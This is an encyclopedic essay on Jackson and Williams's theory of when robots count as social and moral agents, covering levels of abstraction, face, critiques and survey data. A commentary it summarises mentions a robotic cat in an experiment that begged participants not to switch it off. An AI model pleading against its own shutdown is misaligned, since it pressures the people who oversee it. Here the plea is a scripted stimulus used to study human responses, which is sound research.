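# Ryan Blake Jackson's theory of social and moral agency in language-capable robots

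## Background: how robots came to be called social agents

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots deal with each other. Researchers in the field often call robots "social agents", usually without defining the term and sometimes meaning little more than things that behave socially. The computer scientists Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams developed a theory that defines what a robot must be able to do to count as a social agent. The theory also bears on why people hold talking robots to moral standards.

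Jackson earned a doctorate under Williams at the Colorado School of Mines, finishing in the winter of 2021, and then taught for three semesters at Harvey Mudd College. Jackson has held a tenure-track position at Colorado College since the fall of 2023, according to Jackson's personal page, *About Blake*.

Before developing the theory, Jackson and Williams ran experiments on clarification requests, the questions a robot asks to settle what an ambiguous command refers to. In papers from 2018 and 2019, they reported that such a question can weaken people's application of a moral norm. In a 2019 workshop paper, *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, they attributed this effect to people's tendency to see a talking robot as a social and moral agent. They published full definitions in August 2021 in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, where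 they modeled social agency on existing philosophical work about moral agency.

Jackson's doctoral dissertation, *Agency and Influence* (2022), places the 2021 article directly after the introduction and before the experiments. Jackson explained there that social agency had turned out to be central to the research, but that no existing definition suited the way HRI researchers used the term. The early experiments predate the 2021 definitions, so Jackson and Williams cannot have designed them to test those definitions, although the dissertation's order makes the experiments look like applications of the theory.

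### Computers as social actors

Human-robot interaction (HRI) researchers took the idea of a social machine from research on ordinary computers. In a November 1992 talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, the Stanford communication researcher Clifford Nass described laboratory experiments in which people who knew computers well still judged them by rules made for people, such as the rule that praise for someone else is more believable than self-praise (Nass, 1992). Two years later, in the paper that Jackson and Williams treat as the foundation, Nass, Steuer and Tauber claimed that people naturally perceive a computer with certain features, such as the ability to produce language, as a social actor, even though they know it has no feelings, self or human motives.

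The best-known demonstration concerns politeness. People tend to give a kinder answer to someone who asks "how did I do?" than to a third party who asks the same thing, and Nass and colleagues tested whether they would also do this for a computer. Participants completed a tutoring session on a computer and took a test, after which the computer evaluated their performance and praised its own. They then rated the computer, one third on the same machine, one third on a different machine across the room, and one third on paper. Those who used the same machine gave significantly higher ratings, although all three groups answered identical questions in the same order. The researchers had chosen expert users, who would be unlikely to think a computer deserved good manners, and the participants firmly denied having been polite.

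By 1996 Nass and colleagues were making the general claim that the social rules that guide dealings between people also apply between people and computers. The politeness experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, that people followed a social rule toward a machine, which they could do without believing that the machine is anything like a person. The experiment was also about people's behavior, and it left open what a machine would have to do to act socially itself.

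Robotics researchers readily applied the finding to robots, since designers often build them to look friendly and somewhat human. Jackson and Williams noted that people behave socially even toward a Roomba, a small disc-shaped vacuum cleaner. The vocabulary also changed at some point in the move from computers to robots. Nass and colleagues had written about social *actors*, and Jackson and Williams pointed out that they never used the terms "social agents" or "social agency" for computers in their 1994 work.

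### One term, many meanings

The newer terms still spread. Jackson and Williams counted at least 45 papers that used "social agent" or "social agency" at the field's main conference, the ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction, between 2011 and 2020. The figure comes from a keyword search of the ACM Digital Library, linked in a footnote in Jackson's dissertation. The search can show that the terms were common, but not that researchers used them inconsistently. To support that claim, Jackson and Williams individually discussed a smaller set of papers that they selected as representative.

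Researchers had applied the term "social agent" to machines with little in common. These included robots with bodies and characters on a screen, machines shaped like people, like animals and like neither, and some that could not use language. Some ran on their own and others had a human operator. Snackbot, which its developers called a social agent, was a humanlike robot that delivered snacks in a workplace over several months. It was partly autonomous, controlling its own movement while a person picked its destinations, moved its head and mouth, and chose its lines from prepared scripts.

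Researchers' measures of social agency varied as much as their uses of the term. In 2014, Baxter and colleagues used gaze as a proxy for the social agency people attributed to a robot. The same year, Ullman and colleagues used ratings of trustworthiness, intelligence and intentionality to study how a robot's cheating changes people's view of it. Jackson and Williams objected that trustworthiness is a poor indicator, because competing with someone or refusing to cooperate is also social behavior. They thought gaze might be a good measure, but nobody had yet shown that it tracks social agency under any particular definition.

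Jackson and Williams most sharply criticized Ghazali and colleagues, who in 2019 varied a robot's tone of voice, facial expression and head movement and then asked participants how far it seemed "real" and "like a living creature". Ghazali and colleagues defined social agency as the degree to which people perceive a social agent as capable of humanlike social behavior. This definition is circular because it relies on the term "social agent", which they never defined. Their questions also measured how lifelike the robot seemed rather than its social agency, since a robot can insult or compliment a person without seeming alive. An earlier paper from the same group used the terms "social agent" and "social agency" more than 100 times without defining either.

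Other disciplines had defined social agency, but for different purposes. In educational psychology, "social agency theory" is the idea that cues such as a humanlike voice lead learners to treat a teaching program as a conversation partner, and so to try harder to understand it. When archaeologists write about a tool's social agency, they mean the choices and social circumstances of the people who made and used it. HRI researchers, by contrast, ascribe social agency to an individual robot, apart from its makers, whether or not it looks human or helps anyone.

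Jackson and Williams therefore set out to formalize how HRI researchers already used the term. They argued that a shared definition would help researchers understand one another, but that one far from existing usage was unlikely to be adopted. For this reason, they object to accounts that exclude robots researchers routinely call social agents, or that include objects hardly any researcher would describe that way. They also considered the objection that researchers use "social agents" loosely, to mean only "social actors", which would leave no usage worth formalizing. They rejected it because a robot could then be a social agent without having any social agency.

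### Four earlier accounts

Four accounts within HRI had gone beyond casual use. They differ mainly over where a robot's social agency is to be found.

In 1994, Nagao and Takeuchi treated social agency as a property of the machine itself. On their view, a computer is a social agent if it is both autonomous and social. They required both because conversation is a joint activity without a fixed plan, in which people regularly misread one another's beliefs and intentions. To take part, a machine has to decide for itself what to do as the situation changes and cooperate with the others to repair misunderstandings. Nagao and Takeuchi built a system along these lines, which listened to people talking and told them what was causing a misunderstanding.

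Nagao and Takeuchi's conditions for a social interaction are hard to apply to much of HRI. The interaction must involve more than two participants, follow social rules such as turn-taking, take place in a shared situation through several channels (such as speech and facial expression), and allow the machine to take the initiative. Read literally, the first condition rules out a conversation between one person and one robot. Nagao and Takeuchi also separated social interaction from problem solving, whereas much of HRI concerns robots that interact socially while doing a task. Jackson and Williams kept the emphasis on autonomy and sociality but defined both differently.

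*A transition model for cognitions about agency* (Levin, Adams and colleagues, 2013) examines what knowledge people draw on when they reason about agents, and when that knowledge changes. On this account, people at first distinguish sharply between humans and machines. They begin to treat the two alike only on further thought, for example after a robot has defied their expectations. Natural movement or gaze in the robot can shift the judgment, and so can loneliness in the person. The model built on earlier experiments. *Conceptual Change in Beliefs About Agency* (Levin, Steger and colleagues, 2011) cites the group's earlier finding that, when people predict simple behavior, they sharply distinguish computers from humans in intentionality, roughly the having of goals and thoughts about things.

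This is consistent with Nass's results, since someone can be polite to a computer and still expect it to behave like a machine. Nass recorded how people treated a computer, while Levin's group asked what people expected a computer to do.

Jackson and Williams chose not to base their theory on goals and intentions because an ordinary user cannot observe them in a robot. This objection has limited force against Levin and colleagues, whose model concerns what people attribute, since people readily attribute goals they cannot see. Jackson and Williams's stronger argument is that many of the robots HRI researchers had called social agents contained no internal representation of goals or intentions, and the developers who called them that would have known it. A theory meant to capture the field's usage therefore cannot require social agents to have goals.

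In a 2009 article, Pollini argued that social agency arises between a robot and the people around it. A robot designed to respond to what people do becomes a social agent only if people also interpret its behavior as meaningful and therefore credit it with agency, and perhaps with motives. This account explains why people see agency in cars or in simple shapes moving on a screen, which a list of machine features does not make clear. Pollini traced the habit to childhood imagination and held that people can turn dolls, axes or even a home into "temporary social agents".

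Jackson and Williams thought Pollini's account was useful for describing groups and teams, but HRI researchers mostly speak of the social agency of individual robots. They also denied that dolls and axes are social agents. An axe, unlike a robot, cannot change how it acts toward a person depending on what happens. They dispute that attribution is enough to make something a social agent, not Pollini's description of how people attribute agency.

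Alač, Movellan and Tanaka (2011), in *When a robot is social*, accepted that design features are crucial if a robot is to function as a social agent, but also drew attention to the spatial arrangements in which people meet it. Alač (2016), in *Social Robots*, argued from observations of an educational robot that people treat it as a thing and as a social agent at the same time. Alač's evidence was how they touch it, where they stand, and whether they call it "he" or "she". On this view, anyone who ignores the robot's thing-like side will also misunderstand its social side.

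Jackson and Williams did not dispute Alač's observations. They objected that such behavior shows that people are treating a robot as a social agent, but does not establish what a social agent is or which features of the robot's own behavior lead people to treat it as one. An account based on touch and physical presence also does not easily cover the purely digital characters that some HRI researchers call social agents. They regarded their theory as a complement to Alač's work, which seems right, since a definition of social agency cannot replace a record of how people handle a robot in a classroom.

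### Perceived agency

The disagreement with Pollini depends on the difference between being an agent and seeming to be one. There was already a term for seeming to be a moral agent, which is an agent whose actions can do good or harm to others. In 2019 Banks, who had developed a questionnaire on the subject, used "perceived moral agency" to mean the agency and morality that people attribute to a machine, whether or not the machine has either.

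Jackson and Williams adopted the term in their workshop paper and added "perceived social agency" as its counterpart. They knew that some philosophers' definitions would make certain robots moral agents outright, but they left that question aside. They were concerned with what follows once people expect a robot to behave like a member of the community, which depends on people's perception of the robot's agency.

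By 2021 Jackson and Williams had doubts about the term "perceived moral agency". Few HRI researchers had adopted it, and most still wrote "social agency" with no qualifier. The word "perceived" could also leave it unclear what people were perceiving. So they kept the distinction between perceived and actual agency but restated it in terms of what an observer knows about the robot. Perceived agency became the agency a robot has when one considers only what its user can observe, and "actual" agency the agency it has when one also knows what its developer knows. They combined this with their definition of a social agent as an agent whose actions can threaten or affirm someone else's public self-image.

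## What makes a robot a social agent in Jackson and Williams's theory

Jackson and Williams's definition combines a notion of an agent from the philosophy of computing with a notion of social action from the study of politeness.

### Levels of abstraction and agency

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) wanted to discuss the moral conduct of machines without first settling whether machines have minds. They thought people disagree about what counts as an agent partly because they fail to say which facts about a thing they are considering. They proposed first stating a level of abstraction, which is a set of observables, or features an observer can check, each with a definite range of possible values. A car's owner might observe whether it has an alarm, while a mechanic observes the condition of its engine, and both can describe the same car correctly. The choice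 of level can still be criticized, because some levels suit a given purpose better than others.

A thing is an agent at a given level if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other, as when a spam filter takes in mail and sorts it. It is autonomous if it can change its state without a direct outside prompt, as when a robot starts its rounds though nobody has spoken to it. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, as when the spam filter learns its user's preferences. A thing can meet all three requirements without consciousness, feelings or free will.

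Floridi and Sanders used Menace, a tic-tac-toe machine that Donald Michie described in 1961, to show how the answer changes with the level. Menace consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, and the colored beads in each box stand for the possible moves. Its operator picks each move by drawing a bead at random. Menace stops losing after enough games because the operator removes the beads that led to each loss and, after each win or draw, adds more beads of the colors that led to that result.

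An observer who watches only one game sees no learning, so at that level Menace is not adaptable. Over a long series of games, its way of playing visibly changes, and at that level it is an agent. An observer who can also look inside the boxes and read the instructions sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads. At this level Menace is not an agent, because only the contents of the boxes change, not the rules.

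Jackson and Williams applied this method to robots and identified three levels at which people are likely to view a robot. At the user's level, the observer knows how the robot looks, sounds and behaves. At the developer's level, the observer also knows the algorithms by which it perceives the world, stores knowledge and selects actions. At the architecture level, which lies between these, the observer knows which components control the robot, including any remote computer or human operator, but not how each component works. The owner of a personal robot might view it at this level, as might a participant in an experiment after the researchers have explained the setup.

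SnackBot was an office delivery robot whose hidden operator chose where it went and what it said. At the user's level it is an agent, because to someone ordering a snack it appears to respond to people, act on its own and adjust to what happens. At the architecture level it cannot be an agent in its own right, because a person controls much of what it does. Jackson and Williams apply the same rule to a robot that another machine controls remotely, while a robot that does its own computing might be an agent. Moving a program from a robot's body to a server in the next room could therefore mean that the robot is no longer an agent at this level, even if its behavior stayed the same.

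At the developer's level, SnackBot is not an agent either, although the robot and operator together might be, since the operator is an agent. If software replaced the operator, the robot still would not be an agent at this level, because its behavior would follow from deterministic algorithms. Jackson and Williams point out, however, that at the user's level a robot with a human operator may be more likely to count as a social agent than one that runs on its own simple programming.

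### Face and social action

To be a social agent at a given level, an agent must also be capable of social action. Jackson and Williams define social action using the concept of face, which they took from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 book *Politeness*. Face is the public self-image that all members of a society want to preserve and improve. Positive face is a person's wish for others to approve of their self-image and wants, and negative face is the wish to act freely, without imposition. Criticism, insults and boasting threaten the hearer's positive face. Requests, reminders and advice threaten negative face because they press the hearer to do something.

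A social action is any action that threatens or affirms the face of the person it is directed at. SnackBot affirms face when it brings a requested snack, compliments someone's choice or apologizes for a delay, and it threatens face when it asks people to move out of the way. A single remark can do both, because addressing someone treats them as worth talking to but also takes up some of their time.

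The definition deliberately mirrors Floridi and Sanders's account of morality, in which a moral agent is any agent that can do good or harm and a moral patient is anything that can receive either. Likewise, a social patient is anything that has face. Conscious people are both social agents and social patients, but a robot could be only one of the two. If its programmers make it respond badly to insults and well to praise, it is a social patient at the user's level, though it has no face to threaten at the developer's level.

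Jackson and Williams use the term "social actor" for an interactive thing that can perform social actions but lacks autonomy, adaptability or both. A ticket machine that thanks every customer in the same words would plausibly be one. In their summary table, they define a social agent as "anything capable of taking social action" at the level under consideration, and omit the requirement that it be an agent. Under that definition, the ticket machine would be a social agent, and the distinction between actors and agents would disappear. The table is best read as an abbreviation, because the abstract, main text and conclusion all include the requirement.

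Brown and Levinson also proposed a formula for the weight of a face-threatening act:

W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R

Here D(S,H) is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, P(H,S) is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is the degree of imposition, which depends on the culture and the situation. When the act threatens negative face, R includes the time and resources the hearer would have to give up. When it threatens positive face, R reflects the gap between how the hearer wants to be seen and how the act presents them.

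Suppose a delivery robot makes requests of a regular customer and a visiting executive, and distance, power and imposition are each scored from 0 to 5. In this invented example, the customer scores 1 for both distance and power, and the executive scores 4 for both. Asking someone to step aside scores 1 for imposition, and asking them to carry a box upstairs scores 4. Asking the executive to step aside then totals 9, while asking the customer to carry the box totals 6. The smaller favor is the greater threat because of who is being asked, so the robot would have more reason to soften its wording with the executive.

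Jackson and Williams do not think anyone can measure these quantities precisely. They do not see this as a weakness, because they would not expect an exact answer to a question such as "How social is it to hug your grandmother?" They value the formula because it connects face to power, relationships and culture. But it covers only threats to face, so it cannot be used to compare a compliment with a request. Their theory still allows for degrees of social agency, since some robots can affect face in more ways than others.

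A simpler definition would count every communicative action as social. Jackson and Williams concede that this would cover nearly the same cases, since they can hardly think of a meaningful communication that has no effect on face. They prefer face because it gives a closer parallel to moral good and harm, and because it is easier to build into a computer program than alternatives such as a robot's influence on people's emotions. But effects on face alone may be too broad a test. A stalled elevator affects face by restricting people's freedom of action, yet few would call that social. Jackson and Williams avoid a similar result for a driverless car's turn signal partly by noting that the signal has no specific intended addressee. This argument relies on intention, which they designed their theory to do without.

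### Whether agency needs inner states

The main objection to the theory is that behavior is not enough to make a robot a social agent, because real action comes from goals, beliefs or intentions. Cristiano Castelfranchi defended a view of this kind in a 1998 article on social action in AI. As Jackson and Williams describe it, an action is social only if the actor has a goal and acts on beliefs about how the action will serve it, usually by changing another agent's mind. Castelfranchi explicitly denied that an external description of behavior could establish that an action is social. The view has some intuitive appeal. A person who remarks that a room is cold may be asking someone to close the window, but a talking thermometer that announces the temperature is not making a request, even if someone closes the window in response.

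Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, objected to Floridi and Sanders on different grounds. They argued that computer systems remain tied to the people who design and use them, and that calling such systems moral agents distracts from those people's responsibility. They considered the meaning of "artificial agent" still unsettled, so researchers could choose a less misleading term. Johnson had separately argued that artifacts have no intention to act, though they carry their designers' intentions. In a passage quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Johnson called intending to act "the locus of freedom" because it explains how two agents with the same beliefs and desires can behave differently.

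In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf used Floridi and Sanders's method of levels of abstraction to argue against them, highlighting differences between computers and human moral agents. They held that designers remain responsible even for a learning agent that changes its own program.

The philosopher Raul Hakli extended the argument from moral to social interaction. Hakli argues that robots are not autonomous in the sense that matters for persons and moral agents, because nobody can properly hold them responsible. Social interaction typically involves commitments that the participants can hold each other to, so strictly speaking robots cannot take part in it and can only behave in ways that resemble it. Hakli allows that people may still find it useful to take a "social stance" toward a robot, treating it as a social partner.

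Some of this disagreement is about words. Floridi and Sanders use "autonomy" for a much weaker property than Hakli does, and they separate being the source of a harm from being to blame for it. Jackson and Williams likewise leave responsibility out of their theory. Johnson and Miller's warning is therefore about how people might misuse the word "agent" and does not show that the definition is wrong. Hakli's objection is harder to set aside. If a robot promises to return in an hour, the promise can affect a customer's face, which makes it a social action for Jackson and Williams. On Hakli's view, the robot has not committed itself to anything, whereas a person making the same promise would have.

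Jackson and Williams argue that because users cannot observe a robot's inner states, a definition that required real goals would give users no basis for seeing a robot as a social agent. They add that Castelfranchi's definition would exclude neural dialogue systems that may not explicitly represent goals or beliefs, even though what these systems say clearly comes across as social. Imagining that the robot had goals would let users act socially toward it, but would not give the robot the goals it needs to act socially toward them.

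One objection is that Jackson and Williams's own criteria also go beyond what anyone directly observes. To call a robot interactive, an observer must infer that it would have behaved differently without a certain stimulus. If that is allowed, it seems an observer could also infer that someone pulling on a door handle wants to get into the building. They answer that a mindless program for tugging on handles could produce the same movement, and that inferences about causes are smaller and more necessary leaps than inferences about minds.

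Jackson and Williams find support in John Danaher's "ethical behaviorism", which holds that a robot has significant moral status if it behaves in roughly the same way as other beings that have it. Danaher's view allows that inner experience exists and may ultimately be what matters, but holds that people can learn about it only from outward signs. *Do others mind?*, an article on artificial moral agents, also rejects the requirement of internal states as philosophically unsound. Jackson and Williams suggest that their own theory could be called "social behaviorism", though it considers only the behavior a particular observer actually sees, not all the behavior that someone could in principle see.

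Danaher's argument works well at the user's level but is less helpful at the developer's level. There, Jackson and Williams themselves examine the machine's inner workings and conclude from them that it is not an agent. A developer could check for explicit goals in the same way. Developers did call robots without goals social agents, but by Jackson and Williams's own account, most of those robots were not agents of any kind at the developer's level. If the developers' usage shows that goals are unnecessary, it seems to show that adaptability is unnecessary too. But the developers may have been describing how their robots appear to users, in which case their usage is not evidence about the developer's level.

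The three levels also resemble Daniel Dennett's three stances, which are ways of explaining what a thing does. The physical stance explains it by physical makeup, the design stance by what its parts are for, and the intentional stance by beliefs and desires. Jackson and Williams accept that the two loosely resemble each other but reject a one-to-one match. Their developer's level covers algorithms but not hardware, and their architecture level need not include the purpose of the robot as a whole. The more fundamental difference is that a level is a set of information rather than a kind of explanation. A user and a developer could both explain a robot's behavior by its beliefs, perhaps to different extents, while knowing very different things about it. The list of levels is open-ended, so it can include any other set of facts a person might have about a robot.

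### Learning systems at the developer's level

Jackson and Williams hold that most current systems, including deep neural networks, are not adaptable at the developer's level, because what looks like learning only updates the system's state according to fixed rules. Even if nobody fully understands how a network's state produces its behavior, Jackson and Williams regard this as a limit on human understanding, not as evidence of adaptability.

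The argument extends fairly easily to the large language models behind chatbots. During training, a fixed procedure adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In conversation, the weights usually stay the same, and the model's replies change because the preceding text has changed. A developer can describe both processes in much the same way as the changing beads in Menace. The randomness in a chatbot's choice of words doesn't affect the argument, since Menace also chose its moves at random.

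But this conclusion depends on treating the weights as part of the system's state. They could equally count as its rules, because they determine which output follows from which input, and training changes them. Floridi and Sanders noted that when an observer can see that a system stores its transition rules in its internal state, adaptability may follow from interactivity and autonomy. That description fits a neural network at least as well as Jackson and Williams's does. A program that rewrites its own code is an even clearer case of changing rules, although one could object that the computer still executes the code by fixed rules.

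The same difficulty arises with people. Jackson and Williams accept that people are adaptable, but also that they might lose their agency at a level that described every chemical reaction in the brain. They dismiss any level that would eliminate agency from the world as useless for HRI. This is reasonable, but it means that they judge people at a level where learning changes the transition rules, and robots at a level where learning is only a change of state. They see no theoretical reason why a future machine could not be as adaptable as a person, but without a rule for separating state from transition rules, it is unclear what a developer would have to build.

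Adaptability is also a problem at the user's level. Jackson and Williams consider only what a typical person could observe over a fairly short time, and a short encounter may reveal no more learning than a single game against Menace. They acknowledge that several robots and on-screen characters that researchers had called social agents fail their test because they show no sign of adapting. This is a weakness in a theory intended to match the field's usage.

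### Conversation as a rival criterion

In *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, the philosopher Syed AbuMusab proposes a different test, arguing that the ability to converse is enough to make a chatbot a social agent. AbuMusab assumes that AI systems are agents and considers only what makes them social. To count as able to converse, a chatbot must give coherent and relevant replies, keep this up for a reasonable length of time while handling unexpected turns, and succeed at an acceptable rate. AbuMusab suggests that about 70% might be enough, since people do not always succeed either.

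AbuMusab's opponents hold "threshold" accounts, on which a social agent must have beliefs, desires or other higher mental capacities. AbuMusab replies that social agency has many dimensions and comes in degrees, and that threshold accounts would also exclude infants and many animals. One dimension is conversation, which a chatbot can have without the others. As evidence, AbuMusab cites a 2023 study by Ruis and colleagues, which tested whether language models understand implied meanings, such as that someone who answers an invitation with "I have to babysit" is declining it. GPT-4 scored 84%, close to the human range of about 86% to 92%. The result shows a conversational skill, but it cannot show that the model lacked beliefs. AbuMusab assumes for the sake of argument that it did, and otherwise takes no position. An earlier abstract, *Can Large Language Models as Chatbots be Social Agents?*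 (2023), went further, attributing intentions and goals to chatbots. It also listed Jackson and Williams's theory among the existing accounts of robots as social agents and promised a more robust one.

The two tests often agree. Jackson and Williams hold that anything capable of nontrivial communication can threaten face, so any chatbot that passes AbuMusab's test can also perform social actions. A toy bear that says "hi" when a child squeezes its paw is not a social agent on either account. It fails AbuMusab's test because it cannot hold a conversation, and it is at most a social actor in Jackson and Williams's theory. The face-based test has the advantage of directly covering robots that communicate only through movement or sounds. AbuMusab does not exclude such robots, but would need to identify another social property that qualifies them.

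AbuMusab also requires social acceptance. Under this condition, chatbots would not be social agents if everyone regarded them as only a convenient way to search the web, however well they talked. Jackson and Williams set no such condition, but their concept of face may imply a similar one. They describe face as a self-image that exists in other people, so it is hard to see how a machine's insult could threaten it if neither the target nor any bystander took the insult seriously.

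The accounts differ most on whether an observer's knowledge affects a chatbot's agency. AbuMusab places a chatbot on a scale according to how well it converses and how widely people accept it as a conversation partner. For Jackson and Williams, a chatbot can be a social agent to the person typing to it but not an agent at all to the engineer who knows its code.

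## Why talking robots are treated as moral actors

A definition of social agency does not explain why people would blame a robot, or let it influence their own sense of right and wrong. Jackson and Williams offered an explanation in their 2019 workshop paper. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a robot can use language, people see it as a social agent and a member of their community.
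2. People expect such a robot to follow moral norms, and blame it when it breaks them.
3. Members of a community also help to create, change and enforce its norms.
4. A talking robot can therefore change people's moral norms, as well as being judged by them.

Each premise rests on other researchers' findings. People expect talking robots to be more socially and culturally aware than robots that don't talk, regardless of the robots' actual competence, and can come to see a robot as a member of their own group. They blame robots much as they blame people, though perhaps less. Research in behavioral ethics suggests that people's morality is malleable, and in some experiments robots persuaded people or pressured them to conform.

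In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, an experimental paper from the same year, Jackson and Williams named the underlying idea the "Robots As Social and Moral Agents" hypothesis, after Nass's work on computers. They added that a robot could lose people's trust by seeming willing to break a norm, even if it would never do so.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from membership to influence. People may count a robot as one of their group without giving it any say over the group's norms. Even if a robot persuades people, that does not show that its influence comes from membership, since an advertisement can persuade people without belonging to their community. Jackson and Williams accept that many technologies shape morality, so they need to show that talking robots do so differently.

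### Driverless cars and Kismet

Jackson and Williams compared talking robots with two other machines to isolate what is special about the robots. The first is the driverless car. People expect it to make moral choices that traffic law does not cover, such as whether to hit a school bus or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. But it communicates very little beyond what driving requires, so Jackson and Williams call it an "asocial moral agent".

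The second is Kismet, a robot from MIT that makes facial expressions and noises but does not use words. A happy expression when someone enters the room affirms that person's face, or public self-image, and a disgusted one threatens it. Kismet can do almost nothing else, so Jackson and Williams consider it social but hardly moral, whereas they consider most talking robots both.

In the Kismet example, Jackson and Williams assume that communication alone can do little moral harm. Yet they also claim that a robot can weaken a moral norm just by asking a question. If that is right, a robot that could only talk might do considerable harm, so Kismet's lack of language may matter more than its inability to move things around.

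If every driverless car kept the same following distance, human drivers might start to copy it. Jackson and Williams call this influence "passive, incidental, and unintentional", whereas social robots can exert influence "purposefully and actively". They repeated the contrast in 2021, but their definitions there leave out intentions, so they have no grounds for saying that a robot means to change a norm and a car does not. They could reply that a robot seems purposeful to its user, but a car that brakes for a pedestrian also seems purposeful.

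Jackson and Williams's own experiments make the contrast harder to defend, because they concern robots that weaken a norm by accident. Their 2021 article offers a better distinction, which is that the car's influence is "not principally communicative" and so does not affect face. A talking robot addresses a particular person about a particular action, and that person may take its words as a sign that the action is acceptable. This difference does not depend on intentions, but it concerns how the influence works and does not show that a robot's influence is stronger than a car's.

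### How people rate machines' moral agency

In the workshop paper, Jackson and Williams also claimed that social machines have more moral agency than similarly intelligent asocial ones, such as driverless cars. They acknowledged that Banks's 2019 study found no difference in perceived moral agency among various social machines, including robots. That result neither supports nor refutes their claim, because the study didn't compare social machines with asocial ones.

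By 2021, Jackson and Williams objected that some questions in Banks's questionnaire confuse being a moral agent with being morally good. A robot that deliberately hurt someone could score low on these questions, even though it would be acting as a moral agent in their sense. They also noted that the questionnaire covers autonomy and moral thinking but not the capacity to do good or harm. These criticisms are reasonable, but they leave no measurements to support the ranking of robots above cars.

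A later survey, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), did include a car. The researchers asked 975 people in the United States to rate machines, animals, people and objects. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of the 26 entities. To measure moral agency, the researchers asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. They averaged the two answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

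Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored highest for moral agency among the 14 AI systems, at 54.58, and the Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest, at 23.20. An adult human scored 94.28 and a plate 9.33. The car's score was not significantly different from a chimpanzee's. The mental health chatbot Wysa, the humanoid robot Sophia and the companion chatbot Replika had the next highest scores of the AI systems, with no significant differences among the three. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat.

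These results count against Jackson and Williams's ranking, though not decisively. The car's lead over Sophia and the chatbots was small. Participants also thought the car was better able to plan and control itself than the chatbots, so they did not see the car and the chatbots as "similarly intelligent". And a car can easily kill someone, which may have affected answers to questions about harm.

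Language alone does not explain the scores either. Wysa, Sophia and Replika all hold conversations, but Alexa and Siri, which scored lower, also do so in a limited way. The survey also casts doubt on one of Jackson and Williams's reasons for treating Kismet as barely moral. They cited evidence that the more people see something as open to moral harm, the less they see it as a moral agent. Ladak and colleagues found no such trade-off across the machines they surveyed. The Roomba came last on both measures, while Sophia was near the top on both.

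### Agents or depictions of agents

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023), the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer reject the first premise of the 2019 argument, that people see talking robots as social agents. They ask why people chat with robots while knowing that they are machines, and answer that people treat a robot as a depiction of an agent, much like a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. Someone who kicks a ball around with the humanoid robot Asimo can think of it as metal and plastic, as a representation of a character, or as the character itself, and plays along with the character without forgetting that Asimo is a machine.

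This account explains some otherwise odd behavior. When a serving robot said "Cheers!" to a Danish woman, she raised her glass and answered in English. She then spoke to her friends in Danish in front of the robot, which would have been rude if it were a person. In another study, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said it had feelings, but 89% said a person could sell it. On Clark and Fischer's view, these answers are compatible because the feelings belong to the character, while only the machine would be sold.

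Not everyone responds socially to robots. Almost all of Robovie's young visitors returned its greeting, but only 40% of participants in a laboratory study did so when a robotic wheelchair greeted them. Clark and Fischer take such differences as evidence that social responses to machines are not simply automatic. Jackson and Williams's claim that people "naturally" see robots as social agents may therefore be too general.

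Clark and Fischer also offer a different account of blame. They compare a robot to a bakery employee. If the employee insults a customer, the customer may blame the employee but will hold the bakery legally responsible. Likewise, if Asimo dented a car, the car's owner would seek damages from the people responsible for Asimo.

Several researchers challenged this account in commentaries published alongside Clark and Fischer's article. Eng, Chi and Gray compared robots to haunted-house actors, whom visitors run from despite knowing they are actors. They cited an experiment in which a robotic cat begged participants not to switch it off, and some apologized to it or tried to reason with it. In another, people went along with a robot's wrong answers about the length of a line. This resembles the influence Jackson and Williams describe, although the judgment was factual, not moral.

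Franklin, Awad, Ashton and Lagnado argued that the depiction view works for predictable robots but not for those whose behavior surprises even their programmers. People blame such robots in their own right and can blame a robot and its user at the same time. In one study they cited, participants held robots almost as responsible as humans when researchers described the robots as autonomous.

Friedman and Tasimi questioned whether the evidence favors the view that people see robots as depictions of agents. People buy and sell pets, and owners pay for the damage their pets do, but nobody thinks a dog is a depiction of an agent. People may also see robots as real agents with limited minds and little moral standing. Friedman and Tasimi suggested that concern for robots' welfare, for the robots' own sake, would be evidence that people see them as agents, while a lack of concern would fit either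 view.

In their response, Clark and Fischer argue that saying people "see" robots as real agents implies that robots are not real agents. This does not follow, since people also see their doctors as real doctors, which they are. Clark and Fischer also define a genuine social agent as a living being, which rules out robots but does not address how people see them. Their point that depictions produce real feelings and behavior is more convincing. Clark sometimes shouts warnings at characters in crime films, and a person can likewise apologize to a robotic cat while knowing that it is only a depiction. But if their view fits such behavior, it is hard to see what behavior would count against it.

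Another commentary, by Förster, Broz and Neerincx, described how a robot's status can change during an interaction. In their example, a participant taught the names of shapes to Deechee, a childlike humanoid robot. The participant at first spoke to it somewhat as if to a child, then switched to single words, hoping to suit its learning algorithm. When Deechee began saying "done" at the wrong moments, the participant briefly returned to full sentences and told it not to say that. Förster and colleagues concluded that the interaction had led the participant to treat Deechee as a being with wants or emotions.

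This was one participant's behavior and may have been only a habit of speech, but it suggests a difficulty for Jackson and Williams, who tie perceived agency to the information a person has about a robot. The participant's treatment of Deechee changed even though their idea of how it worked apparently had not. Under Jackson and Williams's theory, Deechee can count as a social agent at the user's level throughout, but the theory doesn't explain why the participant treated it as one only some of the time.

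In 2021 Jackson and Williams proposed testing whether people change their minds about a robot's agency when they learn more about how it works. Caruana and Cross, in another commentary on Clark and Fischer, cited similar experiments in which people's behavior, experience and brain activity during an interaction depended on whether they believed a human was controlling the artificial agent. This supports the idea that knowledge of a machine's workings matters, but people may respond differently to a machine without changing their judgment of whether it is an agent.

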